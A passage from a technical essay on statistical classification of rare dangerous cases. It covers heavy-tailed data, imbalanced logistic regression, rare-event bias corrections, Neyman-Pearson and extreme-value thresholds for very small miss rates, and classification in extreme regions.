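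The third effect is that heavier tails let a linear classifier fit larger samples without error. Training data are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts every example on its correct side. This happens when n/d is below a threshold, which for a given covariance is higher when the tails are heavier. Zero training error is therefore weaker evidence than a calculation assuming Gaussian data would suggest. Logistic regression without a penalty also has no finite solution on separable data.

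### When a few factors carry the information

Universality can fail without heavy tails. Mai and Liao consider inputs that are linear combinations of d independent factors. A small, fixed number of these factors are informative and have the form ys + e, where s > 0 is a signal and e is symmetric noise with variance 1. The rest are pure noise.

Together, the many noise factors contribute a Gaussian term to the score, whatever their individual distributions. The informative factors do not average out this way, because there are few of them and a useful classifier gives each a substantial weight. Mai and Liao proved that the training and test error rates match those for Gaussian data if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian.

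Suppose there is one informative factor, with s = √2. If e is Gaussian, the sign of this factor gives the wrong label 7.9% of the time. If e is +1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are the same as in the Gaussian case. But the factor is now always positive for one class and negative for the other, so a classifier that used only this factor would make no errors.

Square loss is a partial exception. Minimising it involves only averages of products of features and labels, so in the limit, training on the real data and training on matched Gaussian data produce equivalent classifiers. Their error rate on real data still depends on the real distribution, so an auditor who calculated it from the matched Gaussian could get it wrong. Square loss also prevents the classifier from exploiting non-Gaussian structure. In simulations with 200 features, 800 training examples and ±1 noise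 in one informative factor, logistic loss gave higher accuracy than square loss with the best ridge penalty, but logistic loss had no such advantage on the matched Gaussian data.

### Why universality says little about rare errors

Even where universality holds, it concerns average error. The limit theorems show that the difference between two probabilities tends to zero. A difference of 0.01 percentage points hardly affects an average error rate of 10%, but it equals a target rate of one in 10,000.

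Suppose the noise in a score is an equally weighted sum of 200 independent factors, each following a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Mai and Liao's theorem allows such factors because it requires only finite fourth moments. The sum is close to Gaussian near its centre, but far out a single large factor can determine the score. The chance that some factor is large enough to push the score past six standard deviations by itself is about 1.2 in 10 million, more than 100 times the Gaussian probability of exceeding that level. If the factors have 4 or fewer degrees of freedom, their fourth moment is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

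### A rare class reduced to its mean

Extreme imbalance simplifies the boundary in another way. Logistic regression with one feature models the probability that an input is dangerous as 1/(1 + e^−(α+βx)) and chooses α and β to maximise the likelihood. At the maximum, two equations hold:

- The fitted probabilities of all the training examples add up to N₁, the number of dangerous examples.
- The same sum with each probability multiplied by its x equals N₁x̄, where x̄ is the mean of the dangerous examples.

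Now let the number of harmless examples, N₀, grow while the dangerous examples stay fixed. If the harmless class has light tails, almost every fitted probability becomes tiny and close to e^(α+βx), and the dangerous examples contribute a negligible amount to the sums. The equations become

N₀ e^α ∫ e^(βx) f₀(x) dx = N₁ and N₀ e^α ∫ x e^(βx) f₀(x) dx = N₁x̄.

Dividing the second by the first gives

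∫ x e^(βx) f₀(x) dx / ∫ e^(βx) f₀(x) dx = x̄.

In *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Owen (2007) proved this result for any number of features. The left-hand side is the mean of the harmless distribution after exponential tilting, which multiplies the density by e^(βx) and rescales it. The slope β makes this tilted mean equal to the mean of the dangerous examples, so those examples affect the slope only through their mean.

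If harmless inputs follow N(0,1), tilting by β gives a Gaussian with mean β and variance 1. With a dangerous mean of 2, the slope is therefore 2, and the log odds are

log(N₁/N₀) + 2(x − 1).

This is the rule that linear discriminant analysis would give if both classes had variance 1, although logistic regression makes no such assumption. In Owen's example, with a single dangerous case at x = 1, the limiting slope is 1. The fitted slope was 1.57 with 10 harmless points, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000.

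The slope would also be 2 if half the dangerous cases lay near −1 and half near 5. To catch the lower group, an auditor would have to set the threshold at about −1, where the classifier also flags 84% of harmless inputs. A single outlier can double the slope. If nine dangerous cases lie at 2 and a tenth at 22, their mean rises from 2 to 4. With several features, such an outlier can also rotate the boundary.

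Real data can come close to this limit. Owen fitted a model with six features to 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active, then replaced the active compounds with a single point at their mean and refitted the model. The intercept changed greatly, but the other coefficients moved by much less than their standard errors, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones. The model's ranking of compounds therefore depended on almost nothing about the active class except its mean.

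Owen suggests fitting a separate regression to each cluster of rare cases, which would help in the example with cases near −1 and 5. He also suggests removing outliers among the rare cases or moving them towards the mean. Either change may improve ordinary performance, but an auditor should first check whether the outliers are the cases with the most serious consequences.

In *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, Glasserman and Li (2021) interpret the same limit differently. Among all distributions with the same mean as the dangerous examples, the tilted distribution is closest to the harmless one in relative entropy, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart. Logistic regression's limiting weights are optimal against this worst case. Glasserman and Li argue that the resulting classifier works better at high specificity than at high sensitivity, which is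 a drawback for screening, where sensitivity matters more.

### What happens when the common class has heavy tails

Suppose harmless inputs follow a Student t distribution instead. For any positive β, e^(βx) grows faster than the density shrinks, so the integral ∫ e^(βx) f₀(x) dx is infinite. For any negative β, the integral diverges in the other tail. No tilt therefore moves the harmless mean onto the dangerous one. Owen's theorem excludes such distributions by requiring the integral, with an extra factor of 1 + |x|, to be finite for every β.

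Owen gives one heavy-tailed example, with harmless inputs from a Cauchy distribution (a t distribution with 1 degree of freedom) and a dangerous case at 1. The slope falls from 0.12 with 10 harmless points to about 0.00001 with 100,000. Owen explains that the Cauchy distribution's tails make the log-likelihood minus infinity for any slope other than zero. This happens because the loss on a harmless input with a high score grows in proportion to x, and the Cauchy distribution has no finite mean. The argument does not cover a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a finite mean, and Owen proves no result for that case.

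A bound for the general case nevertheless follows from the likelihood. The fitted probabilities of the harmless examples add up to at most N₁, so at most 2N₁ of them can have a fitted probability of one half or more. Let x* be the level that a share 2N₁/N₀ of harmless inputs exceed. If the slope is positive, the fitted probability cannot reach one half before x*. The log odds at x̄ also cannot be below −[log(N₀/N₁) + 1 + N₁/N₀], because a flat model with slope zero would then have a higher likelihood. The log odds therefore rise by at most this amount between x̄ and x*, which gives

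β ≤ [log(N₀/N₁) + 1 + N₁/N₀] / (x* − x̄).

The bound's numerator grows like log N₀. For a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, x* grows like N₀^(1/ν), which is much faster, so the slope tends to zero as N₀ grows. If ten dangerous cases have mean 2 and the harmless inputs come from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom centred on 0, the slope is at most 0.35 with a million harmless inputs and 0.05 with a billion. Linear discriminant analysis with the same means and a variance of 3 would give a slope of 0.67. For Gaussian inputs, the bound does not force the slope to zero, because x* grows more slowly than log N₀.

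In a finite sample, x* is roughly the 2N₁-th largest harmless value, so with ten dangerous cases, about twenty extreme harmless inputs can limit how fast the log odds rise, even if a million others would support a steeper slope.

With one feature, a smaller positive slope does not change the ranking of inputs, but it pulls all the fitted probabilities towards the overall frequency of the dangerous class. Far from the data, this happens to be right for two t-distributed classes with the same tail, but it is wrong in the band around the dangerous class. With several independent features, a heavy-tailed feature loses weight while a light-tailed one can keep it, so dangerous inputs that stand out only on the heavy-tailed feature rank lower. Taking the logarithm of a positive feature can help, because it turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, for which moderate tilts exist.

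### Using more than the mean

Changing the loss does not necessarily change the limit. Glasserman and Li proved that a broad class of losses leads to the same limiting weights as logistic regression. Exponential losses do not. For a score u and a constant λ between 0 and 1, these losses assign (1 − λ)e^(−λu) to a dangerous example and λe^((1−λ)u) to a harmless one. The limiting weights then depend on the whole sample of dangerous examples. For two Gaussian classes, they are

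w = [λΣ₁ + (1 − λ)Σ₀]⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Logistic regression corresponds to λ = 0, which leaves out the dangerous class's covariance Σ₁. Values of λ near 1 favour high sensitivity, because a dangerous example with a very low score then incurs a very large loss.

A test on US mortgages from Freddie Mac used information available when each loan was made to predict default within two years. Each classifier's threshold was set to catch 99% of defaults in the training data, and sensitivity on later loans stayed close to 99%. Across eleven test years, logistic regression correctly cleared an average of 25.8% of the loans that did not default, and the exponential loss with λ = 0.9 cleared 29.8%. The exponential loss did better in every year, though by only 0.6 percentage points in 2005. Creating synthetic defaults with SMOTE, which interpolates between nearby rare examples, did not improve logistic regression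 at either high sensitivity or high specificity.

This remedy depends on light tails even more than logistic regression does. If the harmless class has a power-law tail on both sides, the expected exponential loss is infinite for any nonzero slope, even when the distribution has a finite mean. A ridge penalty can also shrink the slope to zero under extreme imbalance. Glasserman and Li cite a proof that the weights of ridge-penalised logistic regression tend to zero in Owen's limit.

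### Correcting probabilities when there are few events

Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the probability of danger when there are few dangerous cases. A small sample of dangerous cases seldom includes the lowest scores the class can produce, so the class looks easier to separate than it is. King and Zeng (2001) studied this bias in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, with wars and similar political events in mind.

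For a simple model with a fixed slope of 1, they derived an approximate bias in the intercept of

(π̄ − 0.5) / [nπ̄(1 − π̄)],

where n is the total sample size and π̄ the average probability of an event. When events are rare, this is close to −1/(2N₁). Ten events make the fitted probabilities about 5% too low in relative terms, whether the sample contains a thousand harmless cases or a million. In King and Zeng's example of 1,042 pairs of countries at war among 303,814 observations, the formula gives a bias of only about 0.05%. They provide a general formula that corrects every coefficient and also reduces the variance of the estimates.

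Their other correction allows for uncertainty in the coefficients. When a probability is small, an error that raises the log odds adds more to it than an equal error in the other direction takes away. Averaging over the uncertainty therefore increases the estimate. If p is the bias-corrected probability and V is the variance of the estimated log odds at that input, the increase is approximately

(0.5 − p) p (1 − p) V.

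For p = 0.001 and V = 0.5, the estimate rises by about a quarter, to 0.00125. V grows with the square of the distance from the data, so the correction matters most for extreme inputs, but the approximation is also least reliable there. King and Zeng offer an alternative, which is to simulate many sets of coefficients, calculate the probability for each and take the average.

Both corrections assume that the log odds are linear. They improve the estimated probabilities under that model, but they cannot show whether the dangerous class consists of two clusters or whether the true log odds level off.

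King and Zeng also show how to save on data collection by keeping every event and only a random sample of non-events. This leaves the slope estimates consistent but inflates the intercept. The remedy is to subtract

log{ [(1 − π)/π] × [q/(1 − q)] },

where π is the share of events in the population and q their share in the sample. For the war data, a sample with equal numbers of events and non-events requires a correction of 5.67. If the linear model may be wrong and the sample is large, they prefer to weight the observations so that the two classes have their population shares. When non-events are costly to collect, they advise against gathering more than roughly two to five times as many non-events as events.

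This design works well for estimating coefficients but poorly for auditing rare false alarms. Sampling five non-events for each of the 1,042 wars gives 5,210 non-events. If a threshold is set so that one non-event in 10,000 exceeds it, a sample of that size contains, on average, only about 0.5 non-events above the threshold. The auditor would have discarded most of the extreme non-events needed to set such a strict threshold.

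### Link functions from extreme value theory

Another approach changes the curve that converts a linear score into a probability, known as the link function. The logistic curve is symmetric: the probability moves away from 0 at the same rate as it approaches 1. With a rare class, most of the data lie at the low end, and there may be little reason to expect the high end to mirror it. Some statisticians therefore replace the logistic curve with the generalized extreme value distribution,

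P(dangerous given x) = exp{ −[1 + ξη]^(−1/ξ) }, with η = α + βx.

Here ξ controls the asymmetry of the curve and does not describe the tail of the inputs.

The table shows how much the choice can matter. Each curve's coefficients give a probability of 0.1% at x = 0 and 1% at x = 1.

| x | Logistic | ξ = −0.5 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
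| 2 | 9.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 51% | 25% | 13% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 91% | 61% | 26% | 15% |

The extra parameter, ξ, can correct a probability curve that rises too steeply or too slowly. But an auditor with few dangerous cases will struggle to estimate it, because the curves differ most at high scores, where there are few data from either class.

The boundary has the same shape for every value of ξ. The probability always increases with η where it is strictly between 0 and 1, so a threshold on the probability is still a threshold on a linear score. Therefore, no choice of ξ can make the probability of danger rise and fall as it does for two t-distributed classes with equal tails.

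When ξ is positive, the formula also gives a probability of exactly zero whenever η is below −1/ξ. Maximum likelihood prevents this for dangerous examples in the training set, because a single such example with probability zero would make the likelihood zero. But a new dangerous input can have a score below −1/ξ, and the model would then treat it as certainly harmless.

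## Setting a threshold for a very small error rate

An auditor often can't change how a classifier scores inputs, only the threshold applied to the scores. To choose the threshold well, the auditor needs to know how the scores of dangerous cases are distributed at the harmless end of the scale, where examples of these rare cases are scarcest.

If everyone agrees on the cost of a miss, the cost formula gives the threshold. Neyman-Pearson classification is an alternative for medical diagnosis and other settings where people cannot agree on a cost or refuse to name one. It seeks the classifier with the lowest false positive rate among those whose false negative rate is at most α. When the distributions are known, the solution is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so the choice of α implies a cost for a miss.

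Suppose scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 2 for dangerous ones. A 5% ceiling on the miss rate puts the threshold at 0.36, and the classifier flags 36% of harmless cases. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 puts the threshold at −1.72, and the classifier flags 96% of harmless cases. If 0.8% of cases are dangerous, as in the MASAI trial, the stricter ceiling makes sense only if one miss is as bad as about 28,500 false alarms.

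As before, X is the negative of a dangerous case's score. The classifier clears any input whose negated score exceeds a cut-off c, so a miss is a dangerous case with X > c.

### Counting held-out cases

If c is set so that the observed false negative rate equals α, the true rate is about as likely to be above α as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, with Gaussian classes and a ceiling of 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. An auditor who wants more confidence that the true rate is below α must therefore set c so that the observed rate is lower than α.

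Their "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with almost any score, calculates how much further. Take n dangerous cases that played no part in training the score, sort their values of X from smallest to largest, and use the k-th smallest as the cut-off. The true false negative rate exceeds α when this value lies below the level that a share α of all dangerous cases exceed. For that to happen, at least k of the n cases must fall below that level, and each does so with probability 1 − α. Therefore

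P(false negative rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n.

The sum gives the exact chance of failure for continuous scores and an upper bound when there are ties. The algorithm picks the smallest k for which the sum is at most δ, the tolerated chance of failure. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the score distribution.

With 400 held-out cancers and α = δ = 5%, the rule gives k = 388. Twelve cancers lie beyond the cut-off, so the observed false negative rate is 3%, below the permitted 5%.

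The guarantee requires the cut-off to be set with cases that weren't used to train the score, so the algorithm trains it on half of the dangerous cases and sets the cut-off with the other half. In their later work on Gaussian classes, Tong and colleagues instead chose this proportion by cross-validation, which reduced false positives, mostly when samples were small. But they acknowledge that the guarantee assumes a proportion fixed in advance. An auditor who uses the same dataset to choose the proportion and set the cut-off therefore loses the strict guarantee.

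### The minimum sample

Even the most cautious choice, k = n, fails with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The rule therefore needs at least

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

held-out dangerous cases. For δ = 5%, that means 59 cases for a ceiling of 5%, 299 for 1% and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The same formula gives the number of error-free cases an auditor must observe to certify a cut-off that is already in place.

Tong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lung-cancer dataset of 181 patients, of whom 150 have adenocarcinoma and 31 have mesothelioma. If mesothelioma is the class that must not be missed, certifying a 5% ceiling on the false negative rate at 95% confidence requires 59 held-out mesothelioma cases. The dataset has only 31, and some of those are needed to train the score. Holding out all 31 would certify a ceiling of 9.2% at best, and holding out 15 would certify 18%.

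With a 5% ceiling, the rule has to use the largest value as the cut-off for any number of held-out cases from the minimum of 59 up to 92. At 92 cases, the average false negative rate is about 1.1%, so the classifier raises more false alarms than the ceiling requires. For Gaussian classes, Tong and colleagues bounded the excess false positive rate by terms that include one of order n^(−1/4), so halving that term takes sixteen times as many held-out cases. The bound also requires n to be at least 4/(αδ), which is 1,600 for α = δ = 5% and 800,000 for a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 with δ unchanged.

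### Conformal methods meet the same limit

Conformal methods also rely on ranks. If n held-out dangerous cases and a new one come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the largest held-out value with probability 1/(n + 1). With 400 cases, setting the cut-off at the largest value gives an average false negative rate of about 0.25%. Lowering the average rate to 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 cases.

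That is fewer than 29,956 because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the held-out samples the auditor might have drawn, so the cut-off from one particular sample can have a much higher false negative rate.

Conformal risk control extends the argument from misses to other losses, and a related method, risk-controlling prediction sets, limits the probability that the loss exceeds its ceiling. Gruffaz and colleagues point out that both have the same limitation as the umbrella algorithm. If the ceiling is too strict for the sample size, only an infinite cut-off can be certified from ranks, so the classifier flags everything.

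### A cut-off from the Gaussian assumption

For smaller samples, Tong and colleagues propose a parametric rule. They make the same assumptions as linear discriminant analysis. If the mean and standard deviation of X were known, the cut-off would be the mean plus z standard deviations, where z is the Gaussian quantile for α (1.64 for 5% and 3.72 for 1 in 10,000). Plugging in estimates would again fail too often, so they use upper bounds:

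c = z√V + W + tS/√n.

Here W and S are the mean and standard deviation of X in the n held-out cases, t is the 1 − δ quantile of a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and V is an upper bound on the variance of the score. The rule has no minimum held-out sample size comparable to the umbrella algorithm's.

The bound V can be very conservative. It assumes that the score varies as much as the data do in their most variable direction, then adds an allowance for estimation error. With 250 training examples, the allowance alone increases the assumed standard deviation by about 16% for 3 features and about 60% for 30. When the score uses only some of the features, the calculation can be restricted to those.

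In simulations, this caution raised the false positive rate. With 1,000 features, 200 training examples per class and α = δ = 10%, the parametric rule exceeded the ceiling in 0.1% of runs and had an average false positive rate of 22.0%. The umbrella algorithm, applied to the same kind of score, exceeded it in 6.8% of runs and had a false positive rate of 18.9%. In another simulation, with 2,000 correlated features and 300 examples per class, the false positive rate was 82.4% for the parametric rule and 24.6% for the umbrella algorithm. Unadjusted discriminant analysis exceeded the ceiling in 76% of runs in the first simulation and in all runs in the second.

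The two rules also differed on a breast-cancer dataset with 22,215 gene-expression measurements from 75 positive and 43 negative subjects. Tong and colleagues treated the positives as the class to protect, set δ to 10%, and repeatedly trained on two thirds of the data. The umbrella algorithm could not run for ceilings of 8% or lower. This is consistent with the formula, which requires 28 positives for a ceiling of 8% and 25 for 9%, since half of the 50 positives in a training set is 25. The parametric rule ran at every ceiling and exceeded it in at most 2.9% of splits. At 9%, where both could run, the parametric rule had a false positive rate of 53.6%, compared with 44.8% for the umbrella algorithm.

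This is a weak test of the Gaussian assumption because each test set had only about 25 positives, so a single miss meant an error rate of about 4%. Tong and colleagues recommend the umbrella algorithm whenever the sample is large enough and the score depends on more than a few features. All their simulated data were Gaussian, and they leave heavy-tailed distributions to future work.

### What a wrong tail costs

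Suppose X follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The auditor knows the mean and variance exactly and is wrong only in assuming that X is Gaussian.

| Target false negative rate | Gaussian cut-off | True false negative rate | True rate ÷ target | Correct cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.3% | 0.65 | 1.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 2.62 |
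| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.64% | 6.4 | 5.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.38% | 38 | 12.8 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.19% | 1,900 | 59.6 |

At a target miss rate of 5%, the Gaussian cut-off is stricter than it needs to be, so a check at that level would reassure the auditor. At a target of 1 in 10,000, however, the classifier misses 38 times as many cases as intended. Lowering the target to 1 in 1,000,000 only halves the actual miss rate.

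Allowances for sampling error are far too small to correct for assuming the wrong distribution shape. With 400 Gaussian cases, allowing for error in the estimated mean and standard deviation raises the cut-off by about 0.23 at 95% confidence, whereas the wrong shape leaves it 9.1 too low. Even if the cautious variance bound moved the cut-off 60% further out, to 5.95, the false negative rate would still be about ten times the target.

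Showing that a cut-off is badly wrong takes fewer held-out cases than certifying a good one. If the true miss rate is 0.38%, a sample of 789 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one miss. A miss in a sample that small would be unlikely at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so finding one suggests that the true rate is higher. Certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 cases without a miss.

Setting the cut-off too high causes false alarms. If X were uniform, no dangerous case would lie more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian cut-off at 3.72 would miss no dangerous cases, but the classifier would needlessly flag every harmless case between the two values.

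### Extending the tail

A tail-only method might use the largest 20 of 400 cases, or the top 5%. In the t example, these lie above roughly 1.36 standard deviations. The target of 1 in 10,000 is 500 times rarer than 5%, so a power law with the correct shape parameter, ξ = 1/3, multiplies that distance by 500^(1/3), or 7.9, and puts the cut-off at 10.8 standard deviations. The true false negative rate there is 1.7 in 10,000, much closer to the target than the Gaussian rule's 38 in 10,000.

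In practice the auditor must estimate ξ. If the tail is known to be a power law, the standard error is about ξ/√k, or 0.07 for 20 cases. Underestimating ξ by that much lowers the cut-off to 6.8 and raises the false negative rate to 6.6 in 10,000, while overestimating it by the same amount gives 17.1 and 0.4 in 10,000. If the data were Gaussian, fitting a power law to the 20 largest values would typically put the cut-off near 6.1 instead of 3.7, and the classifier would clear far fewer harmless cases. An estimator that also allows ξ to be zero or negative avoids assuming a power law, but it is less precise.

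Gruffaz and colleagues cite two earlier applications of extreme value theory to thresholds. In one, Pugh and colleagues (2024) estimated cut-offs that give diagnostic tests a target specificity. This means controlling the false positive rate, so the relevant tail is that of the healthy subjects' test results.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2026) fitted the tail of the error distribution to build conformal prediction intervals for regression. An ordinary conformal interval takes its width from the ranked errors in a held-out sample, and becomes infinitely wide when the required coverage is too high for the sample size. A fitted tail can give a finite width, but the coverage then depends on how well the tail fits. Gruffaz and colleagues note that this work did not include a theoretical analysis of the whole estimation procedure.

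### Extreme Binary Classification step by step

Gruffaz and colleagues apply the same idea to false negative rates below 1/N₁. They start with a rule that clears an input only if its value on a single feature or score lies outside the range of all known dangerous cases. This rule misses no dangerous cases in the training data, but a new one can fall just outside the range. Their method, extreme thresholding, therefore adds a safety margin at each end. The procedure for the upper end is as follows, and the lower end mirrors it.

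**1. Check that there is anything to clear.** The method counts the harmless values beyond the largest dangerous value. Call this number l. If the labels carried no information, the probability that the l largest values all belonged to harmless cases would be

N₀/N × (N₀ − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N₀ − l + 1)/(N − l + 1),

where N₀ is the number of harmless cases and N the total. This is the exact p-value of a permutation test, so there is no need to shuffle the labels thousands of times. If it is not below 5%, the method clears nothing at this end.

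When the classes are equally common, about five harmless values beyond the largest dangerous one are enough. In the card-fraud data, where the dangerous class is very rare, it takes about 1,730.

**2. Test the shape parameter.** The method sets ξ to zero, which gives an exponential tail, unless a second test rejects zero in favour of a negative value at the 1% significance level.

**3. Add a margin.** For ξ = 0, the method takes the K largest dangerous values, with K = √N₁, and calculates their mean excess over the next largest value. Call this mean β̂. (It is unrelated to the false positive rate.) The margin is

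−β̂ log(1 − Q),

where Q is a confidence level that the user picks. For an exactly exponential tail, and ignoring the error in β̂, this margin multiplies the false negative rate by 1 − Q. The largest of 400 dangerous values has an average false negative rate of 1 in 401, and Q = 0.95 reduces it to about 1 in 8,000.

When ξ is negative, the method sets the cut-off at an estimate of the tail's finite endpoint. The estimate is the largest value plus a weighted average of the distances between the (K + 1)-th largest value and the values ranked just below it.

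**4. Combining features.** With several features, the method repeats these steps for each and clears an input if any feature falls outside its range. Misses from different features can add up, so with ten usable features the false negative rate can be ten times that of a single feature. Gruffaz and colleagues did not correct for this in their experiments, to avoid excessive caution when features are correlated.

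### Results on four datasets

The four main datasets were:

- Credit, the card-fraud data, with 30 features.
- Corruption, with records of 303,036 Brazilian public employees, 428 of them in the corruption class.
- ScreenCervical, with 858 patients at a hospital in Caracas.
- ScreenX, with 117 patients from an unnamed cancer-screening trial, in which the classifier would decide who needs a biopsy.

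Gruffaz and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation ten times. They tried their method on the separate features, a logistic regression score, and both together, with Q set to 0.1, 0.9 or 0.95. They ranked methods by the number of harmless cases cleared divided by the number of misses, treating any miss count below 0.1 as 0.1. The table compares their best variant for each dataset with the umbrella algorithm on a logistic score and with the rule that adds no margin. Each cell gives the average number of misses and of harmless cases cleared per test fold.

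| Dataset | Extreme thresholding, best variant | Umbrella algorithm | No margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.2 missed, 4,919 cleared | 0.7 missed, 12,196 cleared | 6.7 missed, 43,402 cleared |
| Corruption | 0.1 missed, 957 cleared | 0.5 missed, 783 cleared | 1.6 missed, 1,744 cleared |
| ScreenCervical | 0.3 missed, 10.3 cleared | 0.4 missed, 12.4 cleared | 0.2 missed, 12.6 cleared |
| ScreenX | 0.3 missed, 7.4 cleared | 0.7 missed, 6.2 cleared | 1.6 missed, 12.6 cleared |

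Picking the best variant after seeing the test results makes the new method look better than it is. The new method also used all the dangerous training cases to set its cut-offs, while the umbrella algorithm set aside 20% of the training data for this, which included about 79 frauds in the Credit dataset.

Extreme thresholding did best on Corruption and ScreenX. On Credit, the best variant was the logistic score with Q = 0.1, which adds almost no margin, and its lead over the umbrella algorithm was smaller than the variation between repetitions. According to the paper's text, the version based on separate features had the best average performance on all three, but it ranks fifth in the Credit table.

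On ScreenCervical, the rule without a margin performed best by far. This is odd because widening the margin can't add misses on the same data, so the two rows presumably also differ in something else. A separate comparison in the paper, which removes parts of the method one at a time, gives the opposite ranking for this dataset.

These miss counts are too high to show that the method can reach very small error rates. In Credit, 0.2 misses among about 98 frauds per fold is a false negative rate of roughly 1 in 490, which is close to 1/N₁ and twenty times a target of 1 in 10,000. In ScreenX, the method would have spared about 37 of the 117 patients a biopsy but missed one or two aggressive cancers, which is not a negligible rate for a trial of this size.

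The extreme method also clears few harmless cases. It flagged 91% of legitimate transactions in Credit and 98% of the employees outside the corruption class in Corruption. In Credit, an ensemble of three conventional classifiers cleared 33,095 transactions per fold with 1.7 misses. The extreme method's lower miss count justifies its extra false alarms only if one missed fraud is as harmful as about 19,000 false alarms, which is implausible for an ordinary card payment. If one miss per fold is tolerable, the ensemble ranks first on both Credit and Corruption.

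The permutation test can also show which features allow confident clearance. In Corruption, tree-based classifiers relied most on salary, but the test rejected salary at both ends of its range. The features it selected were the number and variety of posts a person had held. Nobody in the corruption class had held more than ten distinct positions. However, these features are counts, and Gruffaz and colleagues say their approach is not well suited to discrete data. The permutation formula is only approximate when values tie, and the theory of the margin assumes a continuous distribution.

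### Heavy tails, wrong labels and the theorem

The method excludes positive ξ because, as Gruffaz and colleagues explain, a heavy tail might need a margin so wide that the classifier would clear nothing. That may well be true, but the method should then report that the target is out of reach, and it has no step for doing so. Its test chooses only between zero and negative values of ξ, so it will usually treat heavy-tailed data as exponential.

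In the t example, the largest of 400 cases typically lies at about 4.9 standard deviations, where the false negative rate is 17 in 10,000. The mean excess of the top 20 is about 0.88, so Q = 0.95 adds a margin of 2.6 and moves the cut-off to 7.5, where the rate is 4.9 in 10,000. The margin reduces the rate by a factor of 3.5, compared with 20 for an exponential tail. This is still much better than the Gaussian rule, but an auditor who used Q to assume a 20-fold reduction would underestimate the misses nearly sixfold.

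Wrong labels are another problem, because a single case can determine the cut-off. If a harmless case with an extreme value is labelled dangerous, the cut-off rises to that value and the classifier clears fewer inputs, or none if the permutation test then fails. If the most extreme dangerous case is labelled harmless, the cut-off is too low and the classifier misses more cases than expected. Gruffaz and colleagues tried replacing the maximum with a quantile, but this increased misses when the labels were correct. The umbrella algorithm has some protection when data are plentiful. With 400 cases and a 5% ceiling, it skips the 12 most extreme values, so one mislabelled extreme case hardly moves the cut-off.

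The theorem behind the method also gives no numerical bound on the false negative rate for a sample of 400, or of any other size. Under the theorem, the rate is, with high probability, below a bound that shrinks faster than 1/N₁. With one of the theorem's two failure probabilities set to δ = 5%, that bound is about 22 times a quantity whose rate of decrease is unspecified.

The theorem also assumes that the generalized Pareto approximation improves quickly at high levels. The log-normal distribution fails this condition. The paper lists the t distribution with more than 2 degrees of freedom as satisfying it, although the theorem doesn't cover that distribution because its ξ is positive.

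The margin in the theorem includes an allowance for error in the mean excess. This allowance depends on a constant that is generally unknown, and the practical method drops it. Gruffaz and colleagues say that the theory should serve mainly as motivation, and that a rate below 1/N₁ is a guiding principle rather than a precise target.

They support the simpler margin with simulations of exponential and almost exponential data, using 25, 100 and 500 dangerous cases and 10,000 repetitions. When Q was at least 0.9, the false negative rate was at most 1/(N₁ log N₁), which is about 1 in 460 for 100 cases and 1 in 3,100 for 500. On uniform data, the exponential margin always went past the end of the distribution, so the method instead estimates the endpoint when ξ is negative. None of these simulations had a positive ξ.

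## Classifying inputs more extreme than the data

The methods for choosing a threshold control the false negative rate averaged over all dangerous cases. A classifier can meet such a target and still mislabel most inputs with extreme features. If t is a large distance from the origin, and ‖x‖ is the size of an input x under some norm, then

overall error rate = P(‖X‖ > t) × L_t + P(‖X‖ ≤ t) × (error rate among all other inputs).

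If one input in 1,000 lies beyond t, misclassifying all such inputs adds only 0.1 percentage points to a classifier's overall error rate. Training that minimises average error therefore has little effect on how the classifier behaves beyond t.

Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin (2018), in *On Binary Classification in Extreme Regions*, study L_t directly. For a classifier g,

L_t(g) = P(g(X) ≠ Y given ‖X‖ > t),

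where Y is the true label. They look for the classifier that makes this conditional risk as small as possible as t grows. Since t will eventually exceed every observation, they need an assumption that connects the edge of the data with the region beyond it.

### Radius and direction

Any input can be split into a radius R = ‖X‖ and a direction Θ = X/R. Suppose that all features are positive and share a standard Pareto scale, on which a feature exceeds v with probability 1/v. The assumption, called multivariate regular variation, is that for large t and any r ≥ 1,

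P(R > rt and Θ in B, given R > t) ≈ (1/r) × S(B).

Here B is a set of directions and S(B) is the share of extreme inputs whose direction is in B. Because the right-hand side is a product, radius and direction are nearly independent far from the origin. About half of the inputs beyond t also lie beyond 2t, whatever their direction.

The radius follows a fixed power law, but S can be almost any distribution over directions. The model is therefore parametric along each ray and nonparametric across rays. The raw features need not have heavy tails, because converting them to the Pareto scale makes their tails heavy, but the model still makes an assumption about how the features behave together.

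### Why the best boundary is a cone

Suppose both classes satisfy the assumption with the same tail exponent. With d features on the Pareto scale, and under mild conditions, the density of each class far out is approximately r^−(d+1) × q(θ), where r is the radius and q depends only on the direction θ. The factor r^−(d+1) cancels from the likelihood ratio, which leaves

f₁(x)/f₀(x) ≈ q₁(θ)/q₀(θ).

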